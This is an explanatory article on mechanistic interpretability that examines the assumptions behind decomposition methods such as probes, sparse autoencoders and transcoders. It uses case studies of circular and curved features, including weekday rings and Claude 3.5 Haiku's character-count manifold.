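# The shared assumptions of decomposition-based interpretability and what follows if they fail

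## How decomposition works and what it takes for granted

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its weights, often many billions of numbers, and nobody writes down what each one is for. Researchers study these networks partly out of scientific curiosity and partly for safety. They hope to find faults, such as deception, that tests of a network's outputs could miss.

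Most of this work uses decomposition, which means splitting the network into simpler parts and explaining them one at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) compares this to reverse-engineering an engine or a piece of software. The investigator takes the object apart, forms a hypothesis about what each part does and tests it. If the test fails, either the hypothesis or the division into parts has to change. An engine is built from separate parts, but with a neural network the investigator has to decide where the parts are, and every procedure for finding them assumes something about what a part looks like.

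Those assumptions are few, and many methods share them. Roughly, they are that a network stores each concept as a direction in a space of numbers, that it stores far more concepts than the space has dimensions, which works because few of them are present at once, and that each piece of behaviour depends on a small set of components. A fourth, usually unstated, is that there is one correct way to divide the network up. None of these is true by definition. If one is false, the methods that share it could go wrong together, so it matters exactly what each method does and how much of each assumption it needs.

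### Inside a transformer

The networks at issue are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of d numbers for each token's position, where d is typically in the thousands. Any list of numbers that the network computes at one point for a given input is an activation, and it is convenient to treat it as a vector, an arrow in a d-dimensional space. The running vector has a name of its own, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer k as

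hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ),

where h′ₖ is the stream after the attention step. That step consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from some token positions to others. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Applying the equation over and over shows that the residual stream at any layer equals the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have written. This needs no hypothesis. It follows from the architecture, apart from a rescaling step, normalisation, which researchers usually hold fixed. The contributions of the components add up; whether anything that deserves the name of a concept adds up in the same way is a separate question.

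The MLP computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The function σ acts on each number separately; in the original transformer it is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is the output of one neuron. Neurons are the obvious candidates for parts, so early researchers studied them one at a time. Some neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads are polysemantic too.

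A single coordinate of the residual stream is an even worse candidate for a meaningful unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a short argument for this. Applying an invertible matrix M to the vectors and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that read them changes every coordinate but leaves the model's outputs exactly the same, so no coordinate can have a special status. Inside the MLP, the function σ acts on each coordinate separately, which breaks the symmetry, so it makes sense to ask what a coordinate means there. Elsewhere a meaningful direction might point anywhere, and an investigator needs a method for finding it.

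Researchers use the word "feature" for what such a direction represents, but they disagree on its definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and leaned towards one on which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to. Barez and colleagues mean a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for any concept or relation that a study sets out to measure or manipulate. The choice matters because a network has a definite number of features under the neuron definition, and one could hope to list them all, whereas the loose usage allows as many as researchers choose to study.

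### The methods, from probes to weights

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from an activation. The researcher collects inputs, labels each for the property, records its activation h at some layer and fits a linear function Wh + b to predict the label. A well-known example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without ever seeing a board. According to Lee and colleagues, probes trained to distinguish white discs from black ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% in a middle layer when trained to distinguish the discs of the player to move from the opponent's. The activations were the same in both experiments, and only the property the researchers chose was different. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

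To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as cheerful and gloomy reviews, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get a vector v. While the model writes, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the text becomes more cheerful. The idea goes back to word embeddings, in which adding a fixed "male to female" vector to the vector for "king" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". If steering works, it shows that the later layers respond to v as expected, but other parts of the model may also represent the concept. Barez and colleagues make this point about the direction that turns a model's refusals on and off, which may be one of several structures involved.

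Both techniques begin with a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins without one. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large list, the dictionary. Given an activation h, an encoder computes n strengths and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

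The matrices E and D and the offsets b and c are what the autoencoder learns, and the columns d₁ to dₙ of D are the dictionary. Training goes through the activations that a large body of text produces and minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. Ideally the penalty would count the non-zero strengths, but training works by small adjustments, and a count does not change when a strength changes slightly. The penalty therefore uses the sum of absolute values instead. The autoencoder could lower this sum without making anything sparser by shrinking every z and lengthening every d to match, so designers fix the length of each dᵢ at one. Some newer variants do without this penalty. One of them keeps the k largest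 strengths and sets the rest to zero, with k usually between 32 and 150.

For a residual stream of 4,000 dimensions, a dictionary eight times as large would hold 32,000 directions, of which perhaps a hundred are active on any one token. The training objective has no term for meaning, so people or another language model label each direction after training by looking through the texts on which it is most active. The best-known labelled direction, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased its activation, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

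An SAE describes an activation but not the step that produced it. A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, again through a few active units. Each unit reads one direction and writes another, so it works like the rule "to the extent that this is present, add that". In a cross-layer transcoder, a unit reads the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers replace the MLPs with these units and call the result a replacement model. On a given prompt, they also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from the original run, and add correction terms for the transcoder's errors. The replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt. It is also close to linear, so they can write each unit's activation as a sum of contributions from earlier units and draw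 the whole as a graph. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not explain them.

Circuit analysis means finding a set of connected components that carries out one behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes may be whole components, such as attention heads and MLPs, or features from an SAE or transcoder. When the nodes are whole components, the researcher writes prompts that exercise the behaviour and then ablates components one after another, switching each off or replacing its output with one from an unrelated prompt. The researcher discards components whose ablation makes no difference. If the remaining components still reproduce the behaviour, they are the circuit. In the standard example, two attention heads work together. When a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", one of them, called an induction head, attends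 from the second B to the token that followed the first B and raises the probability of C.

Causal abstraction makes this kind of test stricter. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might implement, with an intermediate variable such as "whose turn it is", and a place where the network keeps that variable. The researcher then runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies the contents of that place from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. The place can be something other than a neuron or a head. Distributed alignment search, one common version of the method, learns a rotation of the activation space, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates and rotates back.

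Parameter decomposition, a newer approach, splits the weights. Its motive is a complaint in Sharkey and colleagues: activations pass through a network's mechanisms but are not the mechanisms, which lie in the weights. The method looks for a way to write a weight matrix as a sum,

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₘ,

such that on any one input the researcher can switch most of the Wᵢ off and leave the output nearly as it was. A further demand is that each part be simple, for example a matrix that reads a single direction and writes a single direction. The demand for simplicity and the demand for few active parts do the work here, since anyone can write a matrix as a sum in endlessly many ways.

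### Concepts as directions

Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature i has a direction wᵢ, and if the presence of several features with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on produces the activation x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear, so the network may compute the features from its input in any way, however nonlinear. They expect networks to represent features linearly because most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a later layer needs only one such multiplication to pick out a feature stored as a direction.

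Two years later Chris Olah, one of the authors of that paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition had run two claims together. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and this comes down to two tenets:

- Composition as addition. When two features are present together, the activation is the sum of what each would contribute alone.
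- Intensity as scaling. More of a feature means a longer vector in the same direction, and a change of length changes nothing except the amount.

Addition and scaling could each fail without the other. Addition fails if the vector for "red" depends on whether "square" is also present. Scaling fails if a short vector and a long vector in the same direction stand for different things. Olah held that the field could drop one-dimensionality without losing much, because a feature that fills a plane or a curved surface can still add and scale, and each meaning on that surface still has one direction to read or push along. If addition and scaling failed, he wrote, it would be "back to the drawing board", and even how to interpret weights would be an open question again.

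In 2024, Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some of the features a network uses are linear directions, from a strong version, in which all of them are. More examples of linear features support the weak version but do not establish the strong one. Smith also discussed the strong feature hypothesis, which combines the strong version with the assumption that every direction has a single meaning a person can understand. If this hypothesis were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model. The added assumption could fail even if every feature were linear, because a network might use some directions for internal bookkeeping, like the counter in a program's loop, that corresponds to nothing in the text it reads or writes.

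Lee and colleagues ask what would refute each version. A single feature with a nonlinear representation would refute the strong version. The weak version seems almost impossible to refute, because its defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was not one of the "some". Yet most papers rely on the weak version. Using Google Scholar, Lee and colleagues counted two new papers containing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A large share of the papers they classified invoke the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a linear method.

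Their remedy is to state the hypothesis for one feature at a time. A claim of linear representation must specify a model M, a location l in the model, a feature f, a distribution D of inputs, a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented at that location if some linear function of the activation predicts it with an average error of at most ε. In OthelloGPT, with a tolerance of 5%, "mine or yours" meets this standard in a middle layer, but "black or white" does not. The result also depends on the choice of inputs. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of one set of analogies like "man is to woman as king is to queen", but under 30% of a larger and more varied set.

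The survey also separates the formation of a representation from its use. A feature has formed when it becomes linearly readable, which a probe tests. The model uses it if a specified intervention on the activation changes the output in the corresponding way, which steering and causal abstraction test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, an earlier paper by Park, Choe and Veitch, drew a similar line between measurement and intervention and connected the two mathematically. But Lee and colleagues point out that the connection holds for the final layer, where the model converts its last activation directly into next-word probabilities. The theorem therefore does not justify probing and steering in the middle layers, where most of this work takes place.

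This makes claims about single features testable, but it leaves open how features make up a whole activation. Even if a thousand features in some model pass the test, each with a readable direction and perhaps a response to intervention, it does not follow that the activations are nothing but a sum of such features, or that the features combine by addition when several occur together. Probes and steering vectors don't require either assumption, but a method that aims to rewrite whole activations as sums requires both.

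### More features than dimensions

Under the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more than d features in a space of d dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. This causes interference, because a reading along one direction picks up a little of every feature that overlaps it. Elhage and colleagues showed in very small networks how superposition can still be useful despite the interference. Superposition also makes features harder to find. If the space held only d features, the search would be fairly easy, because one could look for d directions at right angles to each other and remove each as it turned up.

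Their model takes a list x of feature strengths, compresses it to a shorter vector h = Wx and tries to recover the original as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction for feature i. Take three features and a plane to put them in, and let the directions be unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Any two of the three directions have an inner product of −½. If b is zero and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, then the activation is h = w₁, and its inner products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving 1, 0, 0, which recovers all three feature values exactly from the two numbers in h.

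When features 1 and 2 are both on at full strength, the activation is w₁ + w₂ = (½, √3/2), and the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU turns these into 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the output has the right features but each at half its strength. Unequal strengths make the error worse. With feature 1 at full strength and feature 2 at half, their readings are 0.75 and 0, so feature 2 is missing from the output. With all three features on at full strength, the vectors cancel and every output is 0.

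Whether this trade-off is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active independently on 1% of inputs, about one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature has more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share rises to more than half. The results from the trained models were consistent with this. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a purely linear model always represented the five most important features and ignored the rest. The model with the ReLU did the same when features were frequently active. As features became sparser, it began to represent more than five, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions and later in more complex arrangements, including pentagons and triangles like the one above. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by about +0.31, which a ReLU alone does not remove. In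 the trained models, a slightly negative b removed this overlap, and longer vectors compensated for b also lowering the active feature's output.

In two dimensions the overlaps are large, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions nearly at right angles to one another, so the interference from any one feature can be small. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, and found that it could calculate with features in superposition as well as store them. They proposed that real networks may be noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones, but said it was very unclear how much of the toy results would carry over.

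In a 2025 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal where the toy model first appeared, Anthropic researchers pointed out a second way to read the same equations. The product WᵀW is a table of weights from each feature to every feature. Its diagonal entries are the circuits that copy a feature to itself, and its off-diagonal entries, the −½s of the triangle, are by-products of crowding. If those by-products are negligible in a large model, one can read its weights as showing which features affect which. If they are not, a weight between two features may mean nothing. The researchers suggest that the prospects for a global analysis of a network could depend on whether the by-products are negligible.

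The premise has two halves, and either could fail without the other. If a network has no more features than dimensions, a dictionary larger than the space would split things that belong together. If it has many features but a large number are active at once, a search for sparse sums would return something other than those features. Polysemantic neurons alone do not show that the premise holds, since they can arise for other reasons. Whether neurons in language models are in superposition at all became disputed in 2026.

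### A few components per behaviour

Locality is the premise that a behaviour depends on a small, identifiable set of components. It could be false because a great many components each contribute a little, or because several mechanisms are each sufficient, so that when one is removed the others take over and the behaviour doesn't change. Barez and colleagues observe that an analyst who has found one computation that matters may be unable to tell whether it produces the behaviour alone or jointly with others.

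Like the weak linear hypothesis, locality is a definite claim only once we define its terms. The entire network is always sufficient for everything it does, so we have to specify how few components count as "small" and how much of the behaviour they must preserve. We also have to specify whether the claim is about single inputs or about a behaviour as a whole. A model could use a few components to complete one sentence and a different few for the next, so that every computation was local but no small circuit existed for the skill. Parameter decomposition and attribution graphs from transcoders require locality on each input separately, while a circuit for "identifying the indirect object of a sentence" requires the same few heads across the whole set of prompts.

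### One right answer

Most descriptions of these methods speak of "recovering", "extracting" or "discovering" features, which presupposes that there is something definite to recover. In the technical literature, this is the question of identifiability. Suppose activations are generated as h = D⁎z⁎ plus noise, with a true dictionary D⁎ and sparse true strengths z⁎. The dictionary is identifiable if training finds D⁎ and z⁎, apart from the order of the entries and their scale. In classical dictionary learning, this holds when the true directions overlap little. When they overlap a lot, different sparse combinations can produce the same activation, and the data cannot be used to tell which is correct.

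The triangle shows how that happens. When features 1 and 2 are both on, the activation is (½, √3/2), which has length one. A dictionary of w₁, w₂ and w₃ reconstructs it with two strengths of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. With a fourth entry that points in the direction of the sum, the penalty for the same activation is only λ. If the two features occur together often enough, the training objective favours a dictionary with an entry for the combination, even though the example has only three features by construction. As Sharkey and colleagues remark, a large enough dictionary could hold one entry for every data point, which would be perfectly sparse but explain nothing.

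There may also be no D⁎ to find, whatever the training objective. A larger dictionary might divide an entry for scientists into entries for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, and it is not obvious that any single level of detail is the network's own. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) borrow tools from the physics of systems with structure at many scales. They do not expect a single canonical description; different descriptions may track different scales of the same network.

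Much of the safety case for decomposition depends on this premise. Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature in a model because a complete list would support claims such as "no feature of this kind takes part in that circuit", even about dangers that nobody had thought to look for. If two equally accurate lists can differ, such a claim may be true of one and false of the other. Barez and colleagues now advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features. Under this more modest aim, researchers can no longer infer that a feature is absent from the model because it is missing from the list.

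### Which method needs what

The methods rely on these premises to very different degrees, and for several methods, the premises required depend on what the researcher wants to conclude. An SAE needs only the weak linear hypothesis to find a few hundred useful directions, but it needs the strong one if its dictionary is to count as an inventory. Parameter decomposition does not require concepts to be directions in activation space, but it makes its own sparsity assumption about weights. Circuit analysis with whole heads and MLPs as nodes assumes nothing about directions and relies almost entirely on locality. When the nodes are features, it also inherits every premise of the dictionary that supplied them.

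| Method | Linear representation | Sparse features in superposition | Locality | One correct decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Weak: one chosen feature is linearly readable at one location | None | None | None |
| Steering vector | Weak: adding the vector shifts the intended behaviour, and adding more shifts it further | None, though overlap between directions can cause side effects | Weak: a change at one location is enough to alter the behaviour | None |
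| Sparse autoencoder | Weak for finding some features; strong, with both of Olah's tenets, for listing them all | Full: sparsity selects the dictionary, and superposition is the reason for making it larger than the space | None for building the dictionary; per input for explaining an output by a few entries | None for exploration; full for the claim that the entries are the model's own features |
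| Transcoder | As for the sparse autoencoder, at both the input and the output of the MLP | Full | Per input, for a graph small enough to read | Full for the claim that the graph shows the model's own steps and not an imitation of them |
| Circuit analysis with heads and MLPs | None | None | Strong: the same few components across all prompts for the behaviour | None for "a sufficient circuit"; full for "the circuit" |
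| Circuit analysis with features | As for the dictionary that supplies the features | As for the dictionary | Per input, or strong for a claim about a whole behaviour | As for the dictionary |
| Parameter decomposition | None for activations; the weights must split into a sum of simple parts | Sparsity of weight parts: few active on each input | Per input, among the weight parts | Full for the claim that the parts are the network's mechanisms |

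## Days of the week on a circle: features that are not single directions

The days of the week form a cycle, which a single direction represents badly. If a network stored the day as a position along one direction, with Monday at one end and Sunday at the other, these neighbouring days would be the farthest apart. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models instead represent the days in order around a circle, which takes two dimensions. They found similar circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

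### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues started their search from SAE dictionaries for two models, GPT-2 (a small OpenAI model from 2019) and Mistral 7B. If a feature fills a plane and the dictionary has only two entries for that plane, both entries have to be active on most inputs that involve the feature, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A dictionary with many entries in the plane does better, because one or two of them will lie close to any given point. Entries crowded into a plane point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped entries by the angles between them. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which a set of points varies most. One group in GPT-2 showed the seven days in calendar order around a ring. The ring appeared in the second and third components. The first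 component tracked how strongly the feature was active, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

A ring on a plot might still be two ordinary features drawn against each other. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
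- The feature is a mixture of distributions that do not overlap, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog, each with its own direction and never two at once, would be an example.

Real activations meet neither condition exactly, so the researchers measured how close each group came. For independence, they looked for the rotation at which one coordinate gives the least information about the other. On a circle, one coordinate gives some information about the other at every rotation. For example, if the first coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 1, the second must be 0. For mixtures, they looked for the thin band around a straight line that contains the most points. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score. Most of the other high-scoring groups had no obvious interpretation, and the researchers could not tell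 whether they had failed to understand those groups or features like the days of the week are rare.

### Four days after Monday

Number the days from k = 0 for Monday and put day k at the angle 2πk/7.

| Day | k | Angle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
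| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) |

Going forward m days rotates the point (x, y) by φ = 2πm/7, to (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ). For m = 4 the rotation is 205.7° and takes Monday to Friday. It takes Saturday from 257.1° to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, or Wednesday. Because angles repeat after a full turn, the wrap from Sunday to Monday needs no special rule.

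Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, even though it represents days and months on circles.

To test whether the two larger models use the circle, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to the unit circle. They then replaced, for example, the point for Monday with the point for Thursday, and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the entire activation from a prompt about Thursday. In Mistral, they also tried points across the plane and found that the point's angle encoded the day.

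This is good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle, but it does not show that they then rotate it, and at least one model apparently does not. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to find that Llama-3.1-8B combines the starting month and the number of months in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. A rotation there should leave the answer on a circle of months, but they could not reliably detect such a circle at that token until layers 22 to 25.

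The model adds ordinary numbers instead. For "six months after August" it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation into an unrelated addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. It also distinguished 3 from 15, though both mean March and a rotation on a twelve-point circle would represent them identically.

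The model also uses circles for the addition, representing a sum n partly through pairs of the form cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), with periods T such as 5 and 10. At period 10, the sums 4 and 14 fall on the same point, so the angle gives the last digit. The computation therefore still uses two-dimensional features, but the circles are based on the decimal system rather than the calendar. The researchers studied one model and do not assume that others work the same way.

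### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the circle represented time continuously, points between two days should correspond to times between them. Olah's 2024 note for Anthropic proposed checking whether a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence for a single multidimensional feature over several one-dimensional features that occur together. Engels and colleagues had reported an effect like this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday.

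Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift and concluded that it means little. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. They also gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation halfway to the next day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

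Gupta and colleagues also moved an early-layer activation around the ring in equal steps. The model's later activations and output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Other researchers had found smooth changes, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to steering close to the output. They accept that the seven day-name tokens contribute substantially to this pattern, and that days are unusually likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them. Still, the weekday ring, the standard example of a curved feature, now looks more like seven points that lie on a circle.

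### Counting characters on a curve

A quantity with many values is a better test. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model receives tokens that don't indicate how many characters they contain. It has to compute the length of the current line, the line width used in the document, and whether the next word will fit.

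The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the early-layer activations for each character count. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, a one-dimensional manifold (the general term for a smooth curve or surface), and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the average for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Erasing the six-dimensional subspace strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

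Representing a simple count on a curve through six dimensions helps a model in two ways. First, it keeps the values distinct. Fitting 150 distinct values along one ray would require either very long vectors or very small gaps, and normalisation removes most differences in length anyway. Second, it lets an attention head compare the count i with the width w. A head scores a pair of positions by applying linear maps to their vectors and taking an inner product. If i and w were single numbers, the score would be a multiple of i × w, which grows with both and has no peak where they nearly match. On a circle, a head can rotate one point by δ before comparing, and the score becomes cos(θᵢ + δ − θ_w), which is highest when the width is ahead of the count by exactly δ.

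Haiku's curve for character counts is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that turn it so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, but several heads with different offsets together cover the range. Near the end of the network, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that do not.

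Several heads also build the curve together. In the first layer, each head's output lies roughly along a single ray, and only the sum of the outputs is curved. A head estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97.

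### Why text produces circles

Haiku's curve has an obvious use, but GPT-2's weekday circle does not help it with weekday arithmetic. Two studies from 2026 trace such circles to the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, began with word embeddings, which depend only on how often words occur near each other. How often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the interval between them. In a 12 × 12 table of these frequencies, suitably normalised, each row is therefore the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines, and the embedding of month k, up to a constant, is

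(a₁ cos(2πk/12), a₁ sin(2πk/12), a₂ cos(4πk/12), a₂ sin(4πk/12), …).

The amplitudes aₙ shrink as n grows if co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval, as it roughly does in the data. The first pair then dominates and forms a circle, and the later pairs add ripples. For years, which do not wrap around, the same theory predicts an open, rippled curve. Both shapes appear in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

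In the standard toy model of superposition, features mostly occur independently, and overlap between their directions is only noise. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage. Words that occur together received overlapping directions, and the overlap often helped. For example, "December" raises the network's estimate for "Christmas", usually correctly. The months formed a circle, and a linear decoder with no ReLU recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

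The arrangement also depends on how many dimensions the network has. Given twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations, the network placed them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, used pairs of opposite directions from six, and gave each feature its own perpendicular direction at twelve. A circle can therefore result from fitting correlated features into limited space, and is not by itself a sign that the model calculates with it.

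Prieto and colleagues distinguish such circles from structures that a network builds in order to compute. They trained a small network to give the direction of one American city from another, showing it each pair only once so that co-occurrence carried no information. The network still learned the cities' coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed those directions. By this standard, the weekday circle probably comes from patterns in text, though some models also use it, whereas the character-count curve is part of a calculation.

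### Is a circle still linear?

Engels and colleagues concede in a footnote that their circles are linear in a wider sense, because each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. Olah replies that features need only add and scale to be linear. Under this definition, each circle is a continuous family of rays from the origin, each with a fixed meaning.

The coordinates in the table support this. A probe along the direction of Monday reads 1 on Monday, 0.62 on the days next to it, −0.22 two days away and −0.90 three days away. With seven such probes, one per day, the probe for the right day always gives the highest reading. This holds at any strength, because scaling the point scales all seven readings equally. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) rejects the hypothesis because the effect of some vectors changes with their length, but still says the weekday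 rings can be read out linearly.

Two of Gupta and colleagues' results support the reply more directly. They put each of the seven days in turn into the same passage of web text, and found that changing the passage mostly shifted the seven activations together without changing their arrangement, as addition predicts. When a prompt left the day less certain, as in "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation usually stayed on one day's ray and moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre, as scaling predicts.

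A successful linear probe is weak evidence of how the model stores a quantity. Linear regression on Haiku's activations predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, even though the counts don't lie along a line. Gurnee and colleagues started with such probes and made little progress, because a single direction preserves the order of the counts but discards the dimensions that the attention heads use.

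One can describe the weekday ring using only single directions, either as two features, the cosine and the sine, or as seven, one for each day. Both descriptions are consistent with the strong hypothesis that every feature is a direction, but their features are not separate parts that one can study one at a time. The cosine and sine each largely determine the other, and the seven day directions share two dimensions, with a cosine similarity of 0.62 between neighbouring days.

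### What a sparse autoencoder does to a curve

An SAE can reconstruct a circle exactly. Its strengths cannot be negative, so it needs at least three directions to cover a plane. With three directions 120° apart, a point on the unit circle midway between two of them needs strengths that add up to 2. The total for a midpoint is 1/cos(φ/2), where φ is the angle between neighbouring directions, so it falls to 1.41 with four directions and 1.11 with seven. Each extra direction lowers the sparsity penalty, and no term in the training objective links the directions as parts of one ring. Training therefore favours covering the circle with many narrow entries when the dictionary is large, a pattern known as tiling.

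Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways an SAE might represent a curve. In capture, a few entries span the subspace that contains the curve, and the same few are active everywhere on it. In shattering, each entry is active only on its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, many redundant entries overlap, some broad and some narrow. They trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. The entries needed to reconstruct a curve far outnumbered the dimensions it occupies. On the curve for years, some entries were active for years with the same last digit, and others encoded the decade.

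An analyst who reads one entry (or latent) at a time would label one "Monday" and another "Tuesday". Both labels would be correct, but neither would show that the days are in order or that Sunday is next to Monday. In Haiku, ten dictionary entries cover the character count in overlapping ranges, with one active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. Before testing them on artificial text, Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of entries that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, reports that automatic labels often miss what such entries do in counting. The rotation an attention head performs is also hard to see in this form, because it becomes a long list of interactions between pairs of entries. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". They consider the description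 by entries true but needlessly complicated, though they would not have found the curve without it.

The problem is worse for interventions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that increasing a single entry pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it, which would explain why steering with individual entries is often unreliable. Regrouping the entries afterwards is possible but difficult. Engels and colleagues grouped them by direction, but when Bhalla and colleagues tested this method, it failed to separate the entries for days, colours and temperatures. Grouping entries by whether they are active together or exclude each other worked better.

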